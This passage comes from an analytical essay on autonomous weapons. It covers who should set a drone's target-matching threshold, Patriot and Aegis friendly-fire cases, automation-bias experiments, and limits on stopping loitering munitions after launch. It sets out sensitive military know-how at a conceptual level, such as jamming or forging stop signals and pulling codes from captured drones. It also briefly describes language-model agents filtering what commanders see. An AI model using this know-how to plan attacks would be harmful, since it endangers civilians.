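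This is close to the ownership argument, with the paperwork specified. Devitt acknowledges its weakness, which is that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter because illness changes faster than people can plan for. War is at least as unpredictable. She answers that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that armies can restrict it to the few functions they can plan for. That is a good reason to keep directives narrow and let them expire quickly.

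Her condition about information may become harder to meet. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, examines agents built on large language models that could combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture of the battlefield. Such an agent decides which sensor to trust, what to look for next and how to interpret discrepancies. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports a small convoy, the agent determines what the commander learns about the difference. She notes that there is no public evidence that such agents are central to Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes developing agents for this kind of work. A commander could then sign off on every setting, with plenty of time and a clear head, but know the battlefield only through software's interpretation of it. Davidovic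 concludes that some of these agents have no justifiable use in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

### Whose experience counts

Return to the drone that searches for howitzers, and suppose that one person has to set its threshold alone.

A combat commander knows how much harm enemy howitzers are doing to the troops and which farms still have families on them. But the commander may well read a match score of 0.90 as a 90% chance that the match is correct, which it usually isn't. Having soldiers under fire also constantly tempts the commander to accept weak matches.

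The engineer who built the classifier would not misread the score, and might know that it can misclassify harvesters, but may not know that it is harvest time. Working alone, an engineer may also simply choose the threshold that produces the fewest errors on the test images. That choice treats killing a farmer and missing a howitzer as equally bad, and assumes that objects appear at the front in the same proportions as in the test images.

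Testers are valuable because they have watched the weapon fail, but they would tend to choose the settings that worked best in trials. Those trials may have had more howitzers and fewer tractors than the battlefield, and no enemy trying to fool the camera.

A lawyer can say whether howitzers in that area are lawful targets and what precautions the attack requires, but cannot look up the right confidence threshold. A cautious lawyer might insist on 0.99 and feel safe, even though a score of 0.99 from badly calibrated software can be a poor guide to whether the target is a howitzer. If the drone then hardly ever attacks, the commander may shell the farm instead.

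So combat experience alone is not enough. An infantry veteran who has never seen the classifier fail lacks half of the necessary knowledge, as does an engineer who has never seen the ground. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, proposes that the US military train and certify the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons, and give them a formally recorded skill qualification. He also warns against keeping the authority to launch at unnecessarily high levels of command. A general far from the front probably knows less about the farms than a captain does.

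Devitt suspects that the work suits an unusual kind of officer, one who is patient with detail, comfortable with probabilities and willing to spend many hours in simulation. These qualities matter more for this work than physical courage, though the courage to accept responsibility, which Ramos showed, is as important as ever.

### One signature or two

Since few people will have all this knowledge, an army could require two signatures. The commander would approve the target, the place and the duration, and a technical officer would certify that this software version, at this threshold, is fit for those conditions. Heller cites a similar proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that changing the law-of-war limits stored in a robot should require "two-key permission".

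How much the second signature adds depends on whether the second person really checks. Suppose each person would catch 80% of bad settings. If they check independently, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the technical officer signs because the commander already has, 20% get through, the same as with one signature. The form then looks more reassuring than it should because two people appear to agree, just as the reports Ramos received in Khowst agreed with one another.

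Splitting the work can also leave one person without information the other has. In 1994, American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. According to Cummings, one controller on an airborne control plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighter pilots, did not know this. A commander and a technical officer could fail in the same way if one knew about the harvest, the other knew about the harvesters, and neither told the other.

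Sole ownership avoids that and makes it clear whom to ask afterwards. It is also quicker, which matters when a technical officer is hard to reach from the front. But it also lets one person, perhaps under pressure to produce results, lower a threshold on a day with few targets.

A workable compromise would have the technical officer approve a range for the threshold in advance, say 0.92 to 0.98 for open farmland in daylight with one version of the software. The commander would choose within the range and own the choice. Both would have to sign before the threshold was set below the range or the weapon was used somewhere the range did not cover, and each would state in writing what they had checked. Either of them could raise the threshold or cancel the launch alone, because a mistake in that direction means a missed target, which the commander can often attack another way.

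## What Patriot, Aegis and experiments show about experience

The argument for an experienced owner assumes that experience leads to better settings and fewer mistakes. Air defence is a good place to check this, because American forces have had systems that can fire automatically since the 1980s, and investigators have reconstructed some of the worst mistakes in detail. People supervise these systems, so their record is only indirect evidence about weapons that nobody watches. But it shows who chose the settings, who knew their weaknesses and who could have changed them in time.

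### The Tornado

The Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless somebody stops it.

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions as the Harpy does, was coming straight at them. The object did not answer a radio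 challenge, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were far too wide. They covered the many types available worldwide, and were based on flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the identification challenge. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

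A reply to the challenge would still have saved the aircraft. Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder that answers such challenges automatically. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's transponder before take-off, but it had developed a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working, but the battery had no codes for the simpler, unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft also used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

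The crew also lacked information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, leaving a radio relay at a neighbouring battery as its only link to battalion headquarters. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the machine was choosing targets. With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

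According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), an Army engineering psychologist, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, but only in passing. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because the investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not learned to spot false alarms.

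DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and a more experienced crew could have done little about most of them. Nobody at the console could have narrowed the computer's criteria, repaired the transponder or supplied the missing radios. Someone who had seen many false alarms might have waited a little longer, but that would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

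### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this precaution failed.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom Arms Control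 Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The crew in the Tornado case approved the machine's mistake, while the tactical director in the F/A-18 case didn't realise he was approving anything. According to Hawley, he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. His authority over the batteries didn't help, because he was missing a fact about how two settings worked together. The standby precaution had created that combination only days before, so even someone who knew the Patriot well might never have seen it in training.

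The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took the Patriot out of the fight, though no more ballistic missiles came.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

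This is the same problem as the weapon in the town, on a much larger scale. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about 0.005% per sortie. The rate per observation was even lower, because many batteries could observe the same flight, which made millions of observations possible. But US Patriot units made only eleven engagements, and two of those (18%) were against their own side.

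The Board said the automatic protocol and the training to trust the software would suit a heavy missile attack but suited this war badly. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data links between air-defence systems were much weaker than people assumed.

Hawley traces the crews' trust back much further. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything coming in would be hostile. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. When it entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was delighted with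 the results, despite a clock fault that had stopped one battery from intercepting a Scud and anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

After that war, the Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews and put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training didn't include this information. Evaluators often dismissed such problems as training issues to be fixed later, and most were not fixed. The Army's board of inquiry into the shootdowns criticised training by "rote drills" and said the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

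Hawley has a stake in this history, since he warned the Army about this kind of failure in a 1992 paper, to no effect. Warnings are also easy to find once a disaster has shown which ones mattered. But the British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and the Army's board all criticised how the Army had prepared its crews, so his diagnosis doesn't depend on his word alone.

The remedy is harder to agree on. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley supports that in principle but doubts how much people can do in the role. An Army general asked him how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at this and that it is unreasonable to rely on them to do it well. He would still use a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm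 a crew that tried to approve every shot.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each shot. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from fully automatic engagement. Unlike the standby precaution, Weapon Safe does not turn an order to get ready into an order to fire.

### How a ship's captain configures Aegis

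Aegis, the US Navy's equivalent of Patriot, is also a radar, computer and missile system that can fire by itself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) found that the two systems had very similar functions but that the Navy governed Aegis quite differently.

A ship's crew configures Aegis by entering rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, into the computer. Each rule covers one part of an engagement, and the crew can activate it without activating the others:

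- With no doctrine active, sailors evaluate each radar track themselves and label it friendly, unknown or hostile.
- IFF doctrine automatically challenges aircraft within a chosen area.
- Identification doctrine labels tracks according to their location, speed, course and reply to the challenge.
- Drop-Track doctrine removes tracks that meet the criteria for clutter, such as weather, from the display.
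- Auto SM doctrine picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must decide whether to fire.
- Auto-Special doctrine fires at anything that meets the set parameters unless a person stops it.

If a destroyer expects attack by sea-skimming missiles from the north, its crew could limit Auto-Special to very low, very fast tracks from that direction that give no friendly reply, and leave every other decision to people. An airliner at 12,000 feet would not meet those conditions even if its transponder had failed. By contrast, Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

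The captain also gives the crew written guidance. According to *Battle Orders*, a set of Navy training slides, captains should decide how much latitude the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on watch, has to release them. Captains can use their orders to state who may switch on automatic fire, when, and who must be told. The slides also recommend engagement criteria and pre-planned responses to ready weapons when a ship moves quickly from a quiet situation into combat. A separate set, *Fighting Doctrine*, distinguishes these orders from the fleet's general manuals, which explain in detail how to fight a particular type of ship.

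The crew has to know where the system is weak to write sensible rules. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, so that crews can use this information to develop their ship's doctrine. A crew can then rehearse its planned responses. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual's instruction that sailors keep training until their actions become "almost second nature".

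Pre-planned responses and constant rehearsal could produce rote drills on a ship as easily as in a Patriot battery. The risk should be lower on a ship because the people rehearsing have helped to write the rules and have read about the system's limits. But these documents describe how captains ought to work, and some ships will have fallen short.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis, as Navy documents describe it |
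|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | Apparently the system's developers, using missile types from around the world | The ship's crew, for its own mission, under the captain's orders |
| Who knew the weaknesses | Testers and human-factors specialists; little of it reached operator training | The crew, if it had studied manuals that set out the limits in each mode |
| Who could change the settings | Crews could change the firing mode and launcher status, but narrower criteria needed a software change | The crew could activate each doctrine separately and set its parameters |

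The Navy's arrangement is much closer to ownership as the previous section described it. It may also have been easier to achieve, because several qualified officers and sailors on an Aegis ship share the work of identifying a track, whereas two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements. The ship's crew also lives with its system for months at a time.

A Navy crew following its own guidance might well have fired on the Tornado too. The 1991 manual warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty, and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an aircraft that did not reply.

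### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship.

The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Expecting an attack seems to have influenced how they read the screen, much as it may have influenced Ramos's snipers in Khowst. If the crew had believed the machine, the passengers would probably have lived.

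This makes it hard to argue that more human authority over a weapon is always safer. The Navy had taught its crews to be sceptical of Aegis and make their own judgements, and the Vincennes crew replaced good data with bad. The Patriot crews instead trusted their system when it was wrong. Both groups had been trained but failed to recognise when to trust the machine.

Aegis was new, so the Vincennes crew could draw on little combat experience with it. This makes the case weaker evidence against the value of long practice than it first appears. But long practice might not have been enough. Hawley points out that simulators are worst at preparing people for extreme situations, which are the ones where a human most needs to intervene. A crew that has learned to read every track correctly in an exercise can still misread one when its members believe they are about to die.

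### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents cannot show how often a more experienced crew would have done better, but experiments can compare groups directly. Several have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After answering, they usually received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

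People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, those with a little relied on it too much, and those with the most were better at judging when to trust it. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make a wary crew overconfident. The study is weaker evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

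In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. Each participant judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The cadets changed their answer after 14% of the recommendations and the civilians after 23%. Both groups were most likely to change their answer when the advice came from an algorithm described as well tested.

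Kahn and colleagues take this as some evidence that military education and exposure to AI lead to better-judged trust, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. But the raw gap may reflect skill at recognising aircraft as much as resistance to automation bias. The cadets got 77% right in the practice round, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

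The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were mostly men and more often studied science or engineering. The civilians came from nine countries.

Cadets are also not serving officers, and nearly all of them lack the rank and combat experience that the ownership argument relies on. If they did handle the advice better, something other than rank or combat must explain it, but the study can't show whether veterans would have done better still. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in armed forces as limited. The naval study that Heller cites is discouraging because experience did not help.

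Research outside the armed forces gives a better idea of which kind of experience matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with experiments that did not. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more found it in people with specialist training, such as medical students, who were doing tasks unlike their own work. When experts did a task that matched their real job, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

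These studies are few, and the experts may have done better because they cared more about the answer, not because they knew more. But in the two studies that gave experts unfamiliar tasks, expertise in the general field did not protect them, which is a reason not to appoint a weapon's owner on seniority alone.

How often people see the machine fail may also matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A very reliable weapon might therefore be the hardest to supervise, because its crew gets little practice at catching mistakes.

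None of these experiments closely reproduced the conditions in Kuwait or the Persian Gulf. The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, too short to test vigilance after hours of boredom, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Wrong advice was also common in the experiments. It may be rare on the battlefield, as it was for the Patriot, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that automation bias would then be worse. The experiments also tested how participants responded to a machine's advice about one aircraft at a time, not how they would choose a threshold the night before for a weapon they would be unable to watch.

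In more realistic simulations, the difficulty is separating the software's failures from the crew's. In a 2006 field test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team watched crews again shoot down friendly aircraft, this time simulated, under conditions like those of 2003. The crews' training had gone badly, so it was hard to tell how much the software had contributed. A test with better-trained crews would have separated the two, but would have shown less about the crews the Army actually had.

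### The experience that helped

Rank appears to have helped least. The tactical director was senior to the battery crews and still set off the launch that killed White. Time in combat has had mixed effects. The Army came to trust the automatic mode because of its success in 1991, and the fighting around the Vincennes made its crew more likely to believe they were under attack.

The strongest case is for practice with the particular machine. The Patriot crews had practised, but mostly the routine procedures. Hawley argues for repeated exposure to difficult cases, with expert instructors, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it. His team demonstrated this training with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit and judged the results positive, but did not compare how differently trained crews performed in war. The evidence that such practice prevents shootdowns is therefore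 indirect. It comes from what the Patriot crews lacked and from experiments in which people did better on the kind of task they had experience with.

Hawley says that a Patriot operator needs several years of full-time work just to become competent, while the Army's personnel system keeps moving people to other posts. This experience also goes out of date when the software changes. After the 2006 test, Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than they were getting. An officer who knew one version well might need to qualify again before owning the settings of the next.

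Whoever sets up an unsupervised weapon has to apply that experience before launch. Someone who had seen many false alarms could require an object to match the target profile for several seconds before the weapon attacks, the kind of delay that might have saved the Tornado. The delay would let some real targets escape, and choosing its length would require someone who had seen how long that weapon's false matches last.

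## Stopping a weapon after launch

A delay before firing may also give a person time to call off the attack. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target. Manufacturers advertise most such weapons as having an operator who authorises each strike, monitors it over a two-way data link and can abort it if conditions change. In practice, the operator could abort only if several things went right within a few seconds.

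### What a stop requires

Somebody has to notice that the weapon is going wrong. That person needs the authority to stop it and a way to send it a command before it strikes. The weapon then has to carry out the command and end up somewhere it can't hurt anyone, ideally on the ground with its warhead disarmed.

A supervisor usually depends on video or position reports from the weapon to notice that it should be stopped, and jamming or deliberate radio silence cuts these off. If the stop command uses the same link, the supervisor cannot stop the weapon either.

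A supervisor who must ask a superior before stopping a weapon may run out of time to stop it. Jamming can block that conversation too, and missing equipment can hamper it, as it did for the Patriot battery in Kuwait. The supervisor therefore needs permission in advance to cancel an attack, even though a nervous supervisor may then cancel some good ones.

Operators often have the most trouble contacting a weapon at the end of its flight. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, describes a Ukrainian module called TFL-1 that guides a drone through its last 400 to 500 metres, even if terrain or jamming has cut off the operator. The Singaporean international studies school RSIS (2026) attributes Russia's trouble with jamming Ukrainian drones to AI guidance that needs no link to an operator. But if the link is lost, the operator can't send the drone a stop command.

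A drone that responds to a command to stop still carries a warhead and has to come down somewhere. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people without reaching its target. Kramer reports that some of the AI-guided drones Russia tested exploded on impact while others stayed intact, which could leave live explosives for a passer-by to find.

### A ten-second example

Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second and identifies its target from 300 metres away, so it will strike in ten seconds. One supervisor is watching only this drone, over a working link, and has the authority to stop it. The delays below are assumed values for an alert, practised supervisor.

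| Step | Time taken | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the supervisor | 0.5 s | 285 m |
| Supervisor notices the alert | 2.0 s | 225 m |
| Supervisor recognises the object as a harvester | 3.0 s | 135 m |
| Supervisor decides to stop the attack | 1.5 s | 90 m |
| Command reaches the drone | 0.5 s | 75 m |
| Drone turns away | 1.0 s | 45 m |

The stop takes 8.5 seconds in all, so it takes effect 1.5 seconds before the drone would strike. The drone covers 255 metres in those 8.5 seconds, so it must identify its target from at least that far away for the stop to work. If haze cut that distance to 200 metres, the drone would strike almost two seconds before the stop could take effect. A two-second break in the link at the wrong moment would also make the stop too late.

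Real equipment can leave more time or much less. UNITED24 Media reports that a guidance module from the Ukrainian company TAF Drones can lock on to a target from up to 500 metres, or 150 metres if the target is moving, on a drone flying at up to 120 kilometres an hour. It also has an in-flight abort option. At full speed, the drone covers 500 metres in 15 seconds and 150 metres in 4.5 seconds. A pilot using this kind of module has normally chosen the target already and may need less time to reconsider. But if the drone had chosen a moving target by itself, a supervisor with the delays in the table could not abort in time.

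The drone could circle for 20 seconds before diving, which would give the supervisor time to look properly but also give the enemy time to shoot the drone down.

### One supervisor and twenty drones

If the same supervisor had twenty drones, some might have to wait for the supervisor's attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that any estimate of how many drones one person can control must include this waiting time, because waiting can cause a failure. In the example, a wait of more than 1.5 seconds is enough to cause one.

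The supervisor needs 6.5 seconds to notice each alert, recognise the object and decide. If each drone flags an object at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, the supervisor would get an alert about every 30 seconds and be free nearly 80% of the time. Roughly one alert in six would still wait too long because it arrived while the supervisor was busy with another.

Drones that fly together are likely to detect objects at the same time. If all twenty flagged an object at the same moment, the supervisor could judge only one attack in time. A command to stop the second attack would take effect five seconds after the drone had struck.

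A single command could stop all twenty, but it would cancel the correct attacks along with the mistaken ones. In the earlier open-country example with the strict threshold, nearly nine in ten flagged objects were real targets. A supervisor who has just seen that one target is a harvester would have to decide almost immediately whether to cancel all the other attacks too.

### Limits fixed before launch

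If nobody can reliably stop a weapon in flight, people can fix limits beforehand that end its attack automatically.

A time limit is the simplest way to stop a weapon after launch, since it needs only a working clock. The weapon watching a road in the earlier example had one false positive every five hours on average. If each mission were limited to half an hour, there would be about one false positive in every ten missions. But the limit applies equally to mistaken and correct attacks, so a drone allowed to search for howitzers for 40 minutes can still hit a harvester in the third minute.

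An area limit also depends on the weapon calculating its position correctly. If an enemy's false satellite-navigation signals shift the calculated position by 500 metres, the boundary on the ground shifts by 500 metres too. The Zaporizhzhia drone navigated by visual landmarks, which false radio signals can't move, though snow or bomb damage might make them harder to match. Even an accurate boundary doesn't protect a harvester inside it. Bode and Watts recommend limits on both duration and area, and would keep loitering munitions that work as autonomous weapons out of populated areas.

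A loss-of-link rule determines whether a weapon carries on, circles, returns or ends its flight when it loses contact. On ordinary drones this rule is a setting, as in the drone maker DeltaQuad's manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone that locked on to its target and continued after losing its signal. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target without a connection.

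If a weapon loses its link after launch, continuing the attack is reasonable when a pilot chose the target seconds earlier, but much riskier when the weapon is still searching. If the rule is always to cancel the attack, the enemy can protect a position by jamming around it. Neither rule helps with a weapon launched without a link. The swarm near Bakhmut reportedly cut its own link on purpose, so a rule to end the flight when the link was lost would have defeated the plan.

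Self-destruction blows the weapon up when its mission ends or fails. This denies the enemy a working weapon but can kill people if it happens over a town. Self-neutralisation makes the warhead unable to explode, which is safer for anyone below, but a person who finds the drone can't tell by looking whether it worked. If self-neutralisation failed in 2% of cases, 500 drones that missed their targets would leave about ten live warheads. Both methods need a trigger, usually a clock, a boundary or a lost link, so neither will prevent a mistaken attack that happens before the trigger.

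With a required second confirmation, the weapon may not attack until something besides its first match supports the attack. If a person must give that confirmation, a slow answer or a jammed link prevents the attack. A supervisor who can only veto an attack needs both the time and a mechanism to intervene, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, so the same failures would let the attack go ahead. If twenty drones sent alerts at once and the supervisor could confirm only one in time, the other nineteen would have to break off or circle and request confirmation again.

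Waiting for human approval is usually acceptable against howitzers, which may still be there a minute later, but it can be disastrous against incoming missiles or drones. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring human approval for every interception in a mass drone attack can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under pre-defined rules. Automation bias can also lead operators to approve the system's recommendations without properly checking them.

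A drone flying alone can get a second confirmation only from another sensor. A thermal camera might rule out a cold wooden decoy, but a harvester with a hot engine could pass both checks, and so could a real howitzer with a farmer walking past it.

### Attacks on the stop signal

An enemy can attack the channel used to stop a weapon. The simplest way is to jam it so that the stop command never arrives. A more capable enemy could forge the command and call off a whole wave of drones. Encryption and authentication codes make forgery much harder, but every weapon and control station then needs the right codes. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the codes for one form of identification. An enemy may also recover a weapon and extract its codes. Ukrainian experts could read the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia. If it had held a stop code shared with other drones, they might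 have been able to use that code to stop the next wave.

Designers could instead let the weapon attack only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. Jamming would then end the attack rather than block an order to stop. This is better for civilians near the target, but it makes jamming more useful to the enemy, who may also try to forge the signal.

An enemy can also exploit the moment when a signal returns. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute in August 2026, gives the example of a loitering munition whose software correctly withdraws permission to attack when the weapon loses its link and satellite navigation. If the software restores full permission as soon as the link flickers back or one good position update arrives, an enemy can influence when the weapon attacks by switching a jammer on and off.

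Oktenli proposes that the weapon lose permission immediately but regain it slowly, after the good signals have lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed them, or an operator has approved. If the target track or software version then changed, the weapon would need permission again. He also wants testers to record what the weapon is allowed to do throughout a jamming attack, as well as whether it recognises its targets.

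One objection is that constant jamming would create a safe zone for the enemy. Oktenli answers that a jammed weapon could still navigate, follow a target or relay data, and might still attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agreed. This would make jamming less effective, but somebody would have to decide before launch which kinds of target those were and how much agreement was enough. Somebody would also have to be responsible for setting the length of the recovery delay.

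### The American requirement

In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended, and within other relevant constraints. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Before formal development of a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that the design meets this requirement.

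In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. That period ended in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

The directive also defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one designed to let operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If one person supervised twenty drones and had time to stop only one, a stop button on each drone would hardly achieve that.

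An unsupervised weapon has to end an engagement without an operator, and it can do so only when something it measures crosses a limit that a person has set. A clock can register that 40 minutes have passed, and a navigation system can register that the drone has left its box, but neither can check whether the object ahead is what the commander meant to attack. If the howitzer drone hits a harvester inside the box in the third minute, it has stayed within both limits. The strike would still be an "unintended engagement" under the directive, because nobody meant to attack a harvester.

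Whoever sets the limits therefore has to consider what the weapon might wrongly attack while staying within them. They also have to plan for interference, since the directive lists jamming, false signals, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

The law of war may support the same conclusion. In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), the legal researcher Maxime Nijs imagines a state that fires satellite-guided drones at an enemy headquarters. The enemy jams them, and one hits an apartment building. Nijs argues that the attacker has not directed an attack at civilians, because it aimed at a military target, and that it need not count harm from the enemy's jamming when it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. But the attacker's duty to take constant care to spare civilians may require it to make its weapons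 robust against known interference, for example with a backup to satellite navigation.

The crew launching the howitzer drone would need to know whether its boundary still works under jamming and what the drone does if its position becomes uncertain.

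## Finding and correcting faults in fielded weapons

Suppose the howitzer drone hits a harvester in its third minute, well inside its box. The army probably has many more drones with the same settings, so it needs to fix the fault before the next launch. Somebody has to notice that the attack was a mistake, preserve the evidence, find the cause, change the settings or software, re-test the weapon, distribute the change to every copy and confirm that it worked. Nearly all of these steps are harder if nobody was watching the drone and it blew itself up.

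### What the army loses at each step

An operator with a video link might recognise the harvester just before the strike. Without a link, the army knows only that the drone left and didn't come back, which is also what happens after a successful attack. News of the mistake has to come from local people, the enemy or a later reconnaissance flight, and an army at war may not believe the first two, or may not want to know. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a theory that serious accidents in complex systems are inevitable, and that denial of responsibility and faulty reporting cripple attempts to learn from them.

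The best evidence would be the last camera images, the match score and the drone's calculated position, but these were on board when the warhead exploded. A tough recorder might survive, though the enemy would probably reach it first, as Ukrainian investigators did with the computer in Zaporizhzhia. The drone could instead transmit one picture and its score just before impact, but it would need a transmitter and would have to break radio silence.

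Without such evidence, engineers can't easily tell one cause from another. The software may have mistaken the harvester for a howitzer, the crew may have loaded the wrong threshold, or false navigation signals may have shifted the boundary onto a farm. Each cause needs a different repair by different people. If the engineers guess wrong, they may retrain software that was working and leave the real fault in place.

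Without a recording, they also can't run the corrected software on the drone's original images to see whether it would still attack. They have to photograph other harvesters and hope those machines look enough like the one the drone hit.

A drone without a link can receive new software only on the ground, so somebody has to find each one, perhaps in a crate near the front, and update it. Finally, the army needs to confirm that the mistakes have stopped, but a lack of reports after the update is weak evidence of that if most mistakes went unreported before it.

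### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Correction can be too slow even when people supervise a weapon and it survives its failure. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base was running but did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. A Patriot that fails to fire has the opposite fault to a drone that attacks a harvester, but in both cases the army has to find the fault and get a correction to every copy.

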